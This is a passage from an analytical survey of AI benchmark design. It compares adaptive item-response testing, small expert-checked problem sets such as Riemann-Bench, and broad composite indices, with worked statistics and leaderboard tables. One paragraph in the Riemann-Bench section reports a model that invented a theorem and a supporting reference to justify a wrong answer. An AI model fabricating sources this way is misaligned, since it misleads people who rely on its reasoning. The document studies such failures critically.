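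Adaptive selection's advantage in predicting ranks shrank as tests got longer, from 9.9 places with ten problems to 0.8 with 500. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when using short tests to predict scores on eight full safety benchmarks. With ten problems, adaptive selection reduced the error by 18 to 34% on three of the benchmarks. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. Adaptive testing is therefore mainly a way to save money. It can't provide more information than the full pool of problems, so it doesn't help if the pool has few problems near a frontier model's ability.

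Adaptive tests also give each model a different sequence of problems, which *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) says complicates direct comparison and reproduction. The share of problems a model solves is not a reliable estimate of its score on the whole benchmark, because the most informative problems are not a representative sample, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out.

### Models with the same accuracy

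Li and colleagues used adaptive testing to separate models that ordinary scores cannot. They calibrated their problems on the results of more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, 41 adaptively chosen problems replaced 5,600, with an average error of 0.157 units of ability. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, two models both scored 83.3%, but the one that did better on the harder problems received an ability estimate of 1.2 and the other 0.6.

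It seems natural that solving harder problems should earn more credit, but the two-parameter formula does not work that way. When two models have answered the same problems, the best estimate of ability for each is the value of θ at which

Σ aⱼxⱼ = Σ aⱼpⱼ(θ)

Here xⱼ is 1 if the model solved problem j and 0 if it did not. The left side adds up the discriminations of the solved problems, not their difficulties. The right side is the same function of θ for both models, so two equally accurate models can get different abilities only if one solved problems with higher total discrimination. Li and colleagues used the three-parameter version, which allows for guessing, but that tends to reduce the credit for solving very hard problems. The first of the two models came out ahead because the harder WinoGrande problems also had higher discrimination, so the gap between their estimated abilities is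 only as reliable as the estimates of discrimination.

There is some evidence that the distinction between ability and raw accuracy is real. Li and colleagues split the problems in each benchmark into random halves and ranked the models on both. On WinoGrande, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.981 for ability and 0.943 for raw accuracy. On HellaSwag, raw accuracy already gave 0.994, and ability barely improved on it. They also report that 23% of models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of raw accuracy, though ten places is a small move in a field of thousands.

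### How many test-takers the method needs

Estimates of discrimination need many test-takers, and there are few frontier models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the estimates can be unstable even with results from up to 192 models. They split the models into two groups, picked the 25 problems with the highest discrimination in one group, and checked the same problems in the other. On two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, those problems kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination. One reason is that an infinitely steep curve best fits any problem that happens to divide the tested models perfectly. When they added a statistical penalty for extreme values, the problems kept 68% and 76%.

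With still fewer test-takers, it may be better to assume that all problems discriminate equally well. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) used nine reference models and found that more complex versions of the statistical model fitted the known results better but predicted held-out results worse in three of four categories. A problem's discrimination also depends on its wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined translations of the same grade-school mathematics problems and found an average correlation of only 0.10 between their discriminations in different languages.

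Difficulty is much easier to estimate. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) divided 1,000 open models into two groups of 500 and calculated the difficulty of every MMLU problem separately in each group. The two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.99. But these models came from an open leaderboard that started in 2023, and there are not nearly as many frontier models to test.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) dealt with this shortage by counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. This gave 53 test-takers, nearly all versions of recent models, on 820 new problems. The resulting ability estimates correlated at about 0.99 with plain average scores, so the theory hardly changed the ranking. It was more useful for handling missing answers. At GPT-5.4's highest setting, 2.3% of runs failed for technical reasons, which pushed its average below that of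 the next setting down. Treating the failures as missing restored the expected order.

The 95% confidence intervals reported for these abilities are probably too narrow. Most extend about 0.05 units to either side. If they were accurate, a model's abilities on the 615 public problems and the 205 private ones would typically differ by about 0.04, but the median difference was 0.13. Contamination can't explain this, since all the problems were private when the models took the test.

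Basic item response theory also assumes that one main ability explains the results. AutoformBench fits this assumption well. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one solved. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that such a fit may be common, because all language models first learn to predict internet text. But the assumption fails for some collections of tests, such as the eight safety benchmarks, where a single factor explained only 47% of the variance between models.

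### What happens at the extremes of ability

Estimates of ability become unstable when a model solves nearly everything. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 equally difficult problems with a discrimination of 1. If they solve 500 and 504, their estimated abilities differ by 0.016 units. If they solve 995 and 999, the gap is still four problems, but the estimates differ by 1.6 units, a hundred times as much. That difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error. A wide spread of abilities near the ceiling therefore isn't enough to show that a benchmark can separate its best models if the standard errors aren't reported.

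Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, studied the same weakness in the method of Zhou and colleagues. He refitted the method to 29,309 of their problems and calculated each problem's Fisher information at several levels of ability. At the strongest model's level, 88% of the problems had almost none (less than 0.0001), compared with 70% at the weakest model's level and 21% a quarter of the way up the range of models.

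This is partly because there are too few suitable problems, but also because the method treats each estimated difficulty as exact. Far from a problem's difficulty, the information it provides about a model's ability falls almost exponentially, so a small error in the estimated difficulty changes the result by a factor of several. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over the uncertainty in each difficulty, the share of problems with almost no information about the strongest models fell from 88% to 6.5%. The drop doesn't make the problems informative, but it does mean that the method can't reliably identify which ones are informative about these models, which are the hardest to separate.

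The selection of problems is worse as a result. Mandujano Reyes checked how well 1,000 selected problems reproduced the ranking from the full set. Selecting by the original method gave an agreement of 0.69, and averaging over the uncertainty raised it to 0.87, but random selection gave about 0.89. He attributes random selection's good result to the full-set ranking, which came from the same fitted model that scored every selection, so any reasonably large selection could reproduce it fairly easily. He couldn't reconstruct the arena ranking, so his result neither confirms nor refutes the 0.90 that Zhou and colleagues reported.

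Mandujano Reyes also found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models could be told apart with 95% confidence. This probably overstates the uncertainty. With 29,309 independent problems, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most 0.4 points. The twelve models range from small ones such as Gemma-2B to DeepSeek-V3, so plain scores should separate many more than two pairs.

New models are also harder to measure because the estimates always come from older ones. Li and colleagues calibrated a science test on models released before May 2024 and then tried it on later ones. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The difficulty is greater for a model stronger than all its predecessors. Hofmann and colleagues point out that problems no earlier model has solved all receive practically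 the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test would soon give such a model these problems, but the estimates would not distinguish those only slightly beyond the older models from those that are far harder.

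## The case for a few hard, expert-checked problems

Few problems in older benchmarks reveal much about strong models, and new ones that do are expensive to produce. Designers of small benchmarks accept a short list so that each problem can be hard, correct and new to the models, but they seldom call smallness a virtue in itself. The clearest preference for quality over quantity comes from *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, which put "minimizing false inclusion over maximizing dataset size", accepting the loss of some good questions to avoid keeping bad ones. *DepthCharge* (2026), which tests knowledge through sustained questioning within one field, describes depth and breadth as complementary. AfterQuery, a data vendor, openly lists small size as a drawback of IDE-Bench, its programming benchmark. The team wrote seven of its eight code repositories from scratch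 so that no model could have seen them, and had capacity for only 80 tasks, none of them in Go, Rust or mobile development.

### What a hard problem costs

To separate frontier models, a problem must be hard enough that they fail it at least some of the time, have a definite answer, and be something a person can write with reasonable effort. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that these conditions increasingly conflict. As models improve, problems hard enough to make them fail approach the limits of human expertise, where few people can write them. Research mathematicians reportedly spent months writing the few hundred problems in FrontierMath. Making easier problems longer or more complicated is a poor substitute because it often adds more ambiguity than real difficulty.

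Physicists wrote *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), a test of condensed matter theory, in a shared spreadsheet that let them try each draft problem on four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They kept making a problem harder until all four models failed, and then a second physicist checked the problem and its solution. The trials also exposed ambiguous wording.

Checking questions can take as much work as writing them. An early precedent is GPQA Diamond, the 198-question core of the GPQA science test. It consists, broadly, of the questions that both expert checkers got right and most people from outside the field got wrong. The experts' agreement suggests that the answer key is correct, and the outsiders' failure suggests that the question requires expertise. This rule excluded more than half of the 448 questions in the main set.

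Some of the discarded questions were probably sound. Garre and colleagues put experts' accuracy on GPQA at only 65%, and a question that an expert gets wrong may be faulty or merely difficult. Keeping only questions that experts agree on removes both kinds, so it limits the benchmark's difficulty to what the checkers can answer. Designers accept this because a wrong answer key can ruin a benchmark's reputation. Wei warns in *Successful language model evals* that developers who disagree with how a test graded their model will quickly dismiss the test.

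### Riemann-Bench

Riemann-Bench is an extreme example of this approach. Its maker, Surge AI, sells data and training environments to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still lack something. Mathematics professors, graduate students and former olympiad medallists with doctorates supplied 25 problems from their own research. The problems often took them weeks to solve. Two specialists then solved each problem blind and judged whether it was clear and hard enough. Surge AI revised or dropped problems that failed.

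An expert estimated that the one published example would take 40 to 50 hours. If that is typical, checking all 25 problems twice would take about 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Checking the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam twice at the same rate would take that person over a century.

A small set also makes long, repeated runs affordable. Garre and colleagues let models search the web and run code, and made 100 attempts per problem. From these they could estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solved a problem in c of n attempts, the estimate is

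pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those selections that contain only failures. A model that solves a problem in 6 of 100 attempts has a 6% chance of solving it with one try and a 48% chance with ten.

Repeating each problem can distinguish a model that reliably solves a few problems from one that occasionally solves many. A model that averages 6% on Riemann-Bench might always solve one problem and solve a second problem half the time, in which case it would score about 8% with ten tries per problem. Or it might solve every problem in 6% of attempts, in which case it would score 48% with ten tries. Garre and colleagues had the data to tell these cases apart but reported only the single-try averages.

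The saving matters most for agents, whose attempts can run for hours. AutoformBench allowed up to $200 per task. At that limit, five passes through 25 problems would cost at most $25,000, while one pass through 2,500 could cost $500,000.

Surge AI keeps the problems private, and developers can submit models through a controlled service. When a test is public, models with web access can find the answers online. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 describes the precautions it took for Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic blocked several dozen web addresses and search patterns, then had another model read every transcript for signs of copied answers. A private set avoids most of this work.

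Privacy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Anthropic says in the same report that it corrected "minor issues" in Riemann-Bench's reference answers and grading, so some mistakes had survived two independent checks. The correction also suggests that at least one developer with models in the ranking could see the private answers.

### Reading the failures

With only a few problems, researchers can study how a model failed as well as how often. In the published Riemann-Bench example, the task is to count the algebraic objects of a certain kind that satisfy three conditions. One model replaced the framework in the question with an unrelated theory of "generalized scales", invented a theorem and a reference to support this, and answered 2^299, which was wrong by orders of magnitude. The answer would simply score zero, but the transcript shows that the model built a well-organised argument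 on a false premise, which is more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust it with research.

Garre and colleagues say that this kind of failure recurs across the benchmark, but they give no count. Even with a small set of problems, someone has to choose which failures to read, because a model that succeeds in 6% of 2,500 attempts fails 2,350 times.

Makers of agent benchmarks give similar advice. John Yang, who built ProgramBench, a set of 200 programming tasks, recommended in an interview with Snorkel AI that researchers pick one task and study it closely. Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, writes that a capable model's failure should teach something about the model, not expose an unfair or unclear task. He considers failed runs especially useful for telling whether the model or the task is at fault. This advice supports careful reading more than small benchmarks,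 since anyone can read 25 problems drawn from a large one. But a small benchmark makes it feasible to study every problem this closely before release.

### Launching near zero

At launch, the seven models that Garre and colleagues tested scored between 2% and 6% on Riemann-Bench. Some designers aim for scores this low. A well-known advocate is Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), Press considers a benchmark already obsolete if the best model starts at 80%, and thinks a good one should start between 0.1% and 10%. He also suggests imagining a starting score of −200%, with problems so hard that models could improve a great deal and still solve none. He wants the tasks to be useful ones that people actually do.

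Hard benchmarks are designed to start with low scores because models improve quickly. But low scores also leave little room for differences between models. On Riemann-Bench, the highest and lowest scores were only four points apart, the value of a single problem. Later scores showed that the original ranking meant little.

| Model | Score in the paper | Later leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% |
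| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.2 went from joint last to first among these six. Surge AI explains that it removed a one-hour time limit and retested the models when their services were more stable. The paper had described the models as unconstrained agents, but an hour is short for problems that take specialists a week or more. The reasoning settings may also have differed. The launch scores therefore reflected the time limit and technical faults as well as mathematical ability.

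By late 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led Surge AI's leaderboard with 74.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.6%. OpenAI's models had gained 72 points since GPT-5.2's launch score of 2%. About half of that gain came from the new test conditions, and the rest, from 37.6% to 74.4%, is real progress on these problems. The set now separates models well, with scores from 4.8% to 74.4%, which supports Press's point about headroom. Every score is a multiple of 0.8 points, which fits five attempts per problem, not the 100 in the paper.

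ZeroBench, a set of visual questions, shows that a benchmark can be too hard to tell models apart. When it came out, no model answered any main question correctly on the first try, and with five tries most solved between one and three. Its makers used a larger, easier set of 334 subquestions to tell the models apart, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, answered 81 of them. Among the top ten benchmarks in the health ranking by Zhu and colleagues, ZeroBench has the most headroom and the lowest score for discrimination.

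A model can also score zero because of how a benchmark is graded. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* says that every frontier model scored 0% at launch and that GPT-5.5 later solved the first task. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* points out that some tests check behaviour that the documentation doesn't mention, and proposes giving important tests more weight instead of requiring a model to pass them all. Anthropic found that on 34 of the 200 tasks even the original program passed fewer than 90% of the tests, so a perfect copy would presumably fail those tasks too. Anthropic dropped them and counted the share of tests passed on the rest. With these changes, Claude Opus 5 scored 83% after one session and the older Opus 4.8 scored 80%.

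Designers who get low scores by discarding the questions current models solve can also make new models look stronger than they are. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 gives the example of a model that solves 70% of a set of questions. The designer keeps the 30% it failed, so its score at launch is 0%. If each failure was pure chance, an equally strong new model would score 70%, and readers would mistake this for a breakthrough. The filter also puts the models used for it at a disadvantage against other models.

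Real failures are only partly random, as shash42 acknowledges. On AutoformBench, repeated runs nearly always gave the same result, so the effect there would be small. It can be larger where models are less consistent. A designer can measure it by rerunning the same models on the problems that remain.

shash42 also disputes the goal itself. Developers will train against any benchmark that becomes popular, and will find shortcuts if there are any. At least half the questions in MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images, turned out to be answerable without the image. Designers should therefore try to push scores up by every trick they can find before release, and repair whatever gives way. Press had warned about shortcuts too, though shash42 says that readers overlook that part of his advice.

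### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the depth of its tasks

*Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) presents Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks inspired by real computer work. Each task has its own software environment, a human-written solution, and a set of tests. Scores started much higher on this benchmark, with the best agents just under 65%. By Press's standard that is far too high for a new benchmark, but it is a good range for comparing models, since a set of problems gives the most information about a model when the model solves about half of them.

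Terminal-Bench's designers wanted version 2.0 to have harder tasks and better checks than the first version, which most leading developers had adopted within months. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes an earlier task that required downloading a YouTube video. A solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. For version 2.0, people and language models checked every task at length. The team has since replaced it with harder versions.

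Agent benchmarks like this one are often presented as tests of long stretches of work. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, examined that claim on 734 tasks from six collections, including 39 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it requires, from its depth. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent needs to read one output before choosing the next command. Installing ten known programs takes many operations, but a single script can do it in one turn. Repairing a server may take fewer operations but more turns, if each repair exposes another fault.

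Huang and colleagues told an agent how many turns it had for a task and stopped it when it had used them all. They tried limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns with two models, and estimated the task's depth as the lowest limit under which either model succeeded. Of the 296 computer-generated tasks they counted as solved, 94% needed no more than three turns. The advertised average for one collection was 16.3 turns, but its median depth was 1.

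The tasks written by people were hardly deeper. Of the 37 solved tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89% needed at most three turns, and the median was one. An agent with no turn limit typically took eight, but much of that apparent length came from working in small steps.

This weakens claims about long-horizon work more than it weakens the benchmark. A shallow task can still be hard if the one script that solves it is difficult to write. The measure also depends on the models, and the two in the audit came out well after the tasks. Because it takes the lowest successful limit, a lucky run can make a task look shallower than it is. The audit also left out tasks that needed special hardware or large downloads, and those tasks may be deeper.

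Depth does make tasks harder, however. Among the Terminal-Bench tasks, the correlation between depth and other agents' success rates was −0.49 after allowing for the amount of work. The task authors' difficulty ratings had a correlation of −0.46 with success rates, compared with about −0.1 for the labels that came with the computer-generated tasks. This is good evidence that human experts are useful in making a benchmark, at least for judging which tasks are hard.

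Huang and colleagues also offer a cheaper alternative, which challenges the argument from cost. They had an AI agent build 105 tasks, most of them in six linked segments, at about $1.08 per accepted task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of the tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 17%. Their success rates on a single segment were 88% and 74%. This gap widens over six segments, since 0.88⁶ is 0.46 and 0.74⁶ is 0.16. *DepthCharge* also treats this compounding as an advantage of depth.

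The wider gap is not necessarily stronger evidence, because chance error grows too. If all segments were independent and equally hard, one run of 105 six-segment tasks would separate these two models by about 5 standard errors, while testing the same 630 segments one at a time would separate them by 6.4. Linking segments is worthwhile for testing whether an agent can sustain a long job, but it doesn't get more precision out of fewer tasks.

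The low price also doesn't include the kind of checking that Riemann-Bench paid for. Huang and colleagues accepted a task if its reference solution ran successfully in a fresh environment, which proves that a solution exists but not that the instructions are fair. Of the 90 tasks that all six of their models attempted, 29 went unsolved. Some of those may be good tests for future models and others may be faulty, and the surest way to tell is to have an expert try to solve them.

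## The case for large and broad sets

A small set of very hard problems usually comes from a single field, and the model that does best there may not do best elsewhere. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, but it scored 46 on the whole index, twelve points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Part of Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench may also have been luck, since that test has only 66 tasks.

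### What MMLU, BIG-Bench and HELM were for

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU to find a model's blind spots, so it covers 57 subjects with at least 100 test questions in each. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, but its subject scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Even with only 100 questions per subject, that gap is almost seven standard errors. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects emphasise mathematics or calculation, a pattern that can't be seen from the average alone.

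BIG-Bench (2022) went further, with more than 200 tasks meant to chart what language models can and can't do. Researchers later picked 23 especially difficult ones for BIG-Bench Hard, as *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) recounts. Models came to do well on these tasks too, but the benchmark's successor shows that a test can be both broad and hard. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) argues that many reasoning tests cover only a few skills, so its designers replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests similar skills. When it came out, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%, as *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports.

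HELM, from Stanford, took a more systematic approach to coverage. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) objected that earlier collections did not make clear what they left out. They listed everything a test might cover, chose 16 core scenarios, and named the gaps, such as languages other than English. They also measured seven properties, including accuracy, bias and robustness, wherever they could, covering 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and property. This exposed weaknesses that accuracy alone would not have shown. For example, the model TNLG v2 scored 72.6% on questions about stories but only 38.9% when the researchers altered the text in ways such as adding typos.

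HELM also made models comparable. Before it, models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of its core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues raised that average to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions.

A benchmark can cover many topics and still test some of them narrowly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) praises HELM's range but points out that its only test of sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) consists of English film reviews. Cost also limits breadth. HELM used only 5 of MMLU's 57 subjects, and a slimmer version, described in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), kept the same number "for efficiency".

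### What a large number of problems adds

With enough problems, a benchmark can show where two models differ as well as which is better. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both solved 78% of the reasoning questions, but Claude got 58% of the knowledge questions right and GPT-6 Astra got 50%. That eight-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors. With only 50 questions of each kind, the same gap would be about 0.8 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance.

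Comparing models subject by subject takes far more problems than comparing their overall scores. With 100 questions in a subject, two models scoring near 50% have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Across 57 subjects, two equally strong models would still show about three gaps that large by chance.

Size matters even more for rare failures. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake on one routine request in 200. A test of 66 such requests has a 28% chance of catching at least one mistake, while a test of 3,000 would catch about 15. Showing at two standard errors that this model is better than one that fails twice as often takes roughly 2,400 requests. A small set of research problems can't measure this failure rate because it contains no routine requests.

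Advocates of breadth also argue that a broad benchmark is harder to train for. Hendrycks and colleagues expected a diverse set of tasks, tested without special training for each, to stop models from scoring well by exploiting accidental cues in one dataset. Composite scores also limit the benefit of narrow training. If a test counts for 5% of an index, a ten-point gain on that test raises the index by half a point. But breadth doesn't protect against a leak of the whole test, and it didn't keep MMLU from becoming easy.

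### Counting independent signals

These arguments assume that different subjects measure different things. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tested that assumption on 22 benchmarks, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. For each benchmark they made a grid with a row for every problem and a column for every model, and entered 1 for a solved problem and 0 for a failure. (For some benchmarks they had only scores for groups of problems.) They subtracted each row's average, so that only the differences between models remained. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then split those differences into independent axes and gave the share that each axis explains. If the shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the effective dimensionality is

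ED = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

If one axis explains everything, the result is 1, and every problem ranks the models essentially the same way. Four equally important axes give 4. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 1.5, because the formula gives small axes little weight.

| Benchmark | Advertised content | Effective dimensionality | Expected from random results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Practical coding | 28.9 | 135 |
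| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 7.9 | 106 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 academic subjects | 6.8 | 47 |
| LiveBench | Several kinds of task | 5.9 | 140 |
| BFCL | 20 categories of function calling | 1.5 | 98 |

The values for all 22 benchmarks ran from 1.2 to 33, with another version of BigCodeBench the highest. The four lowest aren't comparable with the rest because Sha and Zhao had only three to seven group scores for each, and the value can't exceed that number. Without those four, the highest value is still 22 times the lowest, which is BFCL's. Some of that gap comes from differences in grid size. When Sha and Zhao cut both grids to 300 problems and 50 models, BigCodeBench had a value of 19.7 and BFCL 1.5, a thirteenfold difference.

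High values are also less trustworthy than low ones, because chance differences in which problems models solve can raise effective dimensionality. If models solved BigCodeBench's problems at random, its effective dimensionality would be about 135. Sha and Zhao compared its axes with those from shuffled data and found that only eight were larger than chance would produce. When they split the models into random halves, the first axis was much the same in both, the second was less consistent, and the others did not match reliably. Three axes were enough to reproduce the ranking of the models almost perfectly. BigCodeBench seems to measure more abilities than BFCL, but far fewer than 29 separate ones.

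The low values show that a benchmark can cover many subjects without measuring many different abilities. Sha and Zhao found an effective dimensionality of 1.1 for MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects when they used one score per subject instead of individual problems. The average correlation between two subjects was 0.95, and between mathematics and physics it was 0.99. A table of results by subject would therefore mostly repeat the overall score 14 times. BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, has separate categories for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, and models that did well in one did well in the others.

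Topic variety didn't explain BigCodeBench's high effective dimensionality either. A hundred of its tasks that all used the same software library had a value of about 18, and a hundred spread over seven libraries had about 19. Sha and Zhao attribute the high value to differences in the logic the tasks require. Their evidence is indirect, because the features they could measure explained only 10.6% of the variation in how tasks correlate, and some of the rest must be chance.

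Another of Sha and Zhao's results favours breadth. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered six benchmarks and 4,576 models, had an effective dimensionality of only 1.7. Benchmark scores correlate highly in any group that includes both very weak and very strong models, because the strong ones are better at nearly everything. They therefore sorted the models by overall score and analysed 500 at a time. Effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. If this also holds for frontier models, which are the hardest to tell apart, the choice of subjects on a test matters more for them than for models in the upper middle.

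### When one subject dominates the average

A test can cover many subjects and still give most of its weight to one. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) found in *The Flaw of Averages* that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that also covers physics, chemistry, geography and environmental science.

Having more questions in some subjects than others can reverse a ranking. Suppose a science test has 800 biology questions and 50 in each of four other subjects. One model gets 90% in biology and 50% in the other subjects, for an overall score of 82%. Another gets 78% in every subject, so it ranks second. If all five subjects counted equally, the first model would score 58% and rank below the second, which would still score 78%.

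Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a measure called Harmony to warn of such cases. They divide a benchmark into k groups of similar problems. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the problems, wᵢ, which shrinks if the model's accuracy there, aᵢ, is far from its overall accuracy, μ:

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

The constant b sets how quickly the weight shrinks, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its highest possible value:

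H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

Harmony is 1 when all groups are the same size and the model does equally well in each, and 0 when one group has all the weight. In the invented example, the specialist's Harmony is almost 0. The generalist is equally good at everything but gets only 0.48 because the subjects differ so much in size. A low value can therefore result from uneven group sizes, uneven performance or both.

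Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models. When they removed problems that were very similar to others, scores hardly changed on the benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony. They removed more problems where Harmony was lower, from 5% to half of the set, so larger changes were to be expected there and don't prove that the low-Harmony averages were misleading. The groups Harmony compares also come from how each model spreads its predictions over possible words, and may not match the subjects a reader has in mind. The simplest remedy is for designers to report each subject's score and say how they weight the average, which doesn't require Harmony.

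### Sustained questioning in one field

Some of the evidence for unevenness comes from *DepthCharge*, which tests how deep a model's knowledge of a field goes. It starts with general questions, picks up concepts from the model's answers, and asks about those in increasing detail, with 30 questions at each level. To compute the score, it multiplies the accuracy at each level by the accuracies at all earlier levels, then adds up the products. A model with accuracies of 80%, 50% and 50% on three levels has products of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and a score of 1.4.

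The experiment tested five frontier models, identified only by letters, in four fields, and no model led everywhere. Overall accuracy ranged from 73% to 87%, while the depth scores ranged from 3.45 to 7.55.

| Model | Medicine | Constitutional law | Ancient Rome | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.55 | 6.49 | 4.96 | 5.33 |
| B | 5.41 | 4.16 | 5.36 | 5.06 |
| C | 5.17 | 5.22 | 4.79 | 6.06 |
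| D | 4.85 | 6.94 | 5.24 | 6.21 |
| E | 3.52 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 3.45 |

*DepthCharge* gives a standard error of 0.3 for model A's score in medicine. If the other scores are about as precise, A's lead over D in medicine is more than six standard errors, and D's lead over A in quantum computing is about two. B's lead of 0.12 on ancient Rome is too small to be meaningful. That leaves one fairly convincing reversal among five models, which is weak evidence. The paper presents its rankings as something that broad benchmarks hide, but the models are anonymous, so readers can't look up how they rank on MMLU or any other broad test. The reversal does suggest that testing one field deeply is a poor substitute for testing several.

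### Nine tests in one index

The Intelligence Index is a compromise between the two approaches. It achieves breadth by combining nine tests, most of them small and hard. Five of the nine are new or revised in version 5. The table lists their sizes and weights, from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the leading models at launch. The last column shows how much the index rises when a model solves one more problem.

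| Test | Problems | Weight | Leading model | Index points per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 91 | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Uses ratings |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.008 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5% | Muse Wonder Full | 0.05 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real code) | 132 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.11 |
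| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 66 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 15% | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 10% | GPT-6 Astra | 0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (knowledge, hallucination) | 3,000 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.003 for accuracy |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 |

Six models each led at least one of the nine tests, which is good evidence against relying on any single test, even if a few of those leads are luck. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

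The index has 5,156 problems, but it is only as precise as a much smaller test because its six smallest components, with 499 problems in total, carry 70% of the weight. One physics problem counts as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond. The choice of problems alone gives a score like Claude's a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, excluding AA-Briefcase, which uses ratings instead of percentages. Claude's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra therefore doesn't show which model is better.

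What counts as "better" in a combined score depends on how its parts are weighted. Artificial Analysis weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at a quarter each, which is a judgement about what matters. Claude leads GPT-6 Astra by four points on FrontierCode and trails it by four on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the first test to the second would cut Claude's overall lead by 0.8 points, which is most of that lead. A physics laboratory would have good reason to ignore the total and choose GPT-6 Astra, which leads on both science tests.

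Sha and Zhao measured the effect of such choices on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When they drew weights for its six benchmarks at random, the top model changed in 38% of the draws. When they kept the weights close to equal, it still changed in 12%. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. These percentages don't carry over to the Intelligence Index, which has fewer contenders near the top than a leaderboard with thousands of models, but a one-point lead on the Index could also depend on the weights.

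The index also has gaps of its own. It consists mainly of English text, and Artificial Analysis tests images, speech and other languages separately.

### Choosing domains by value

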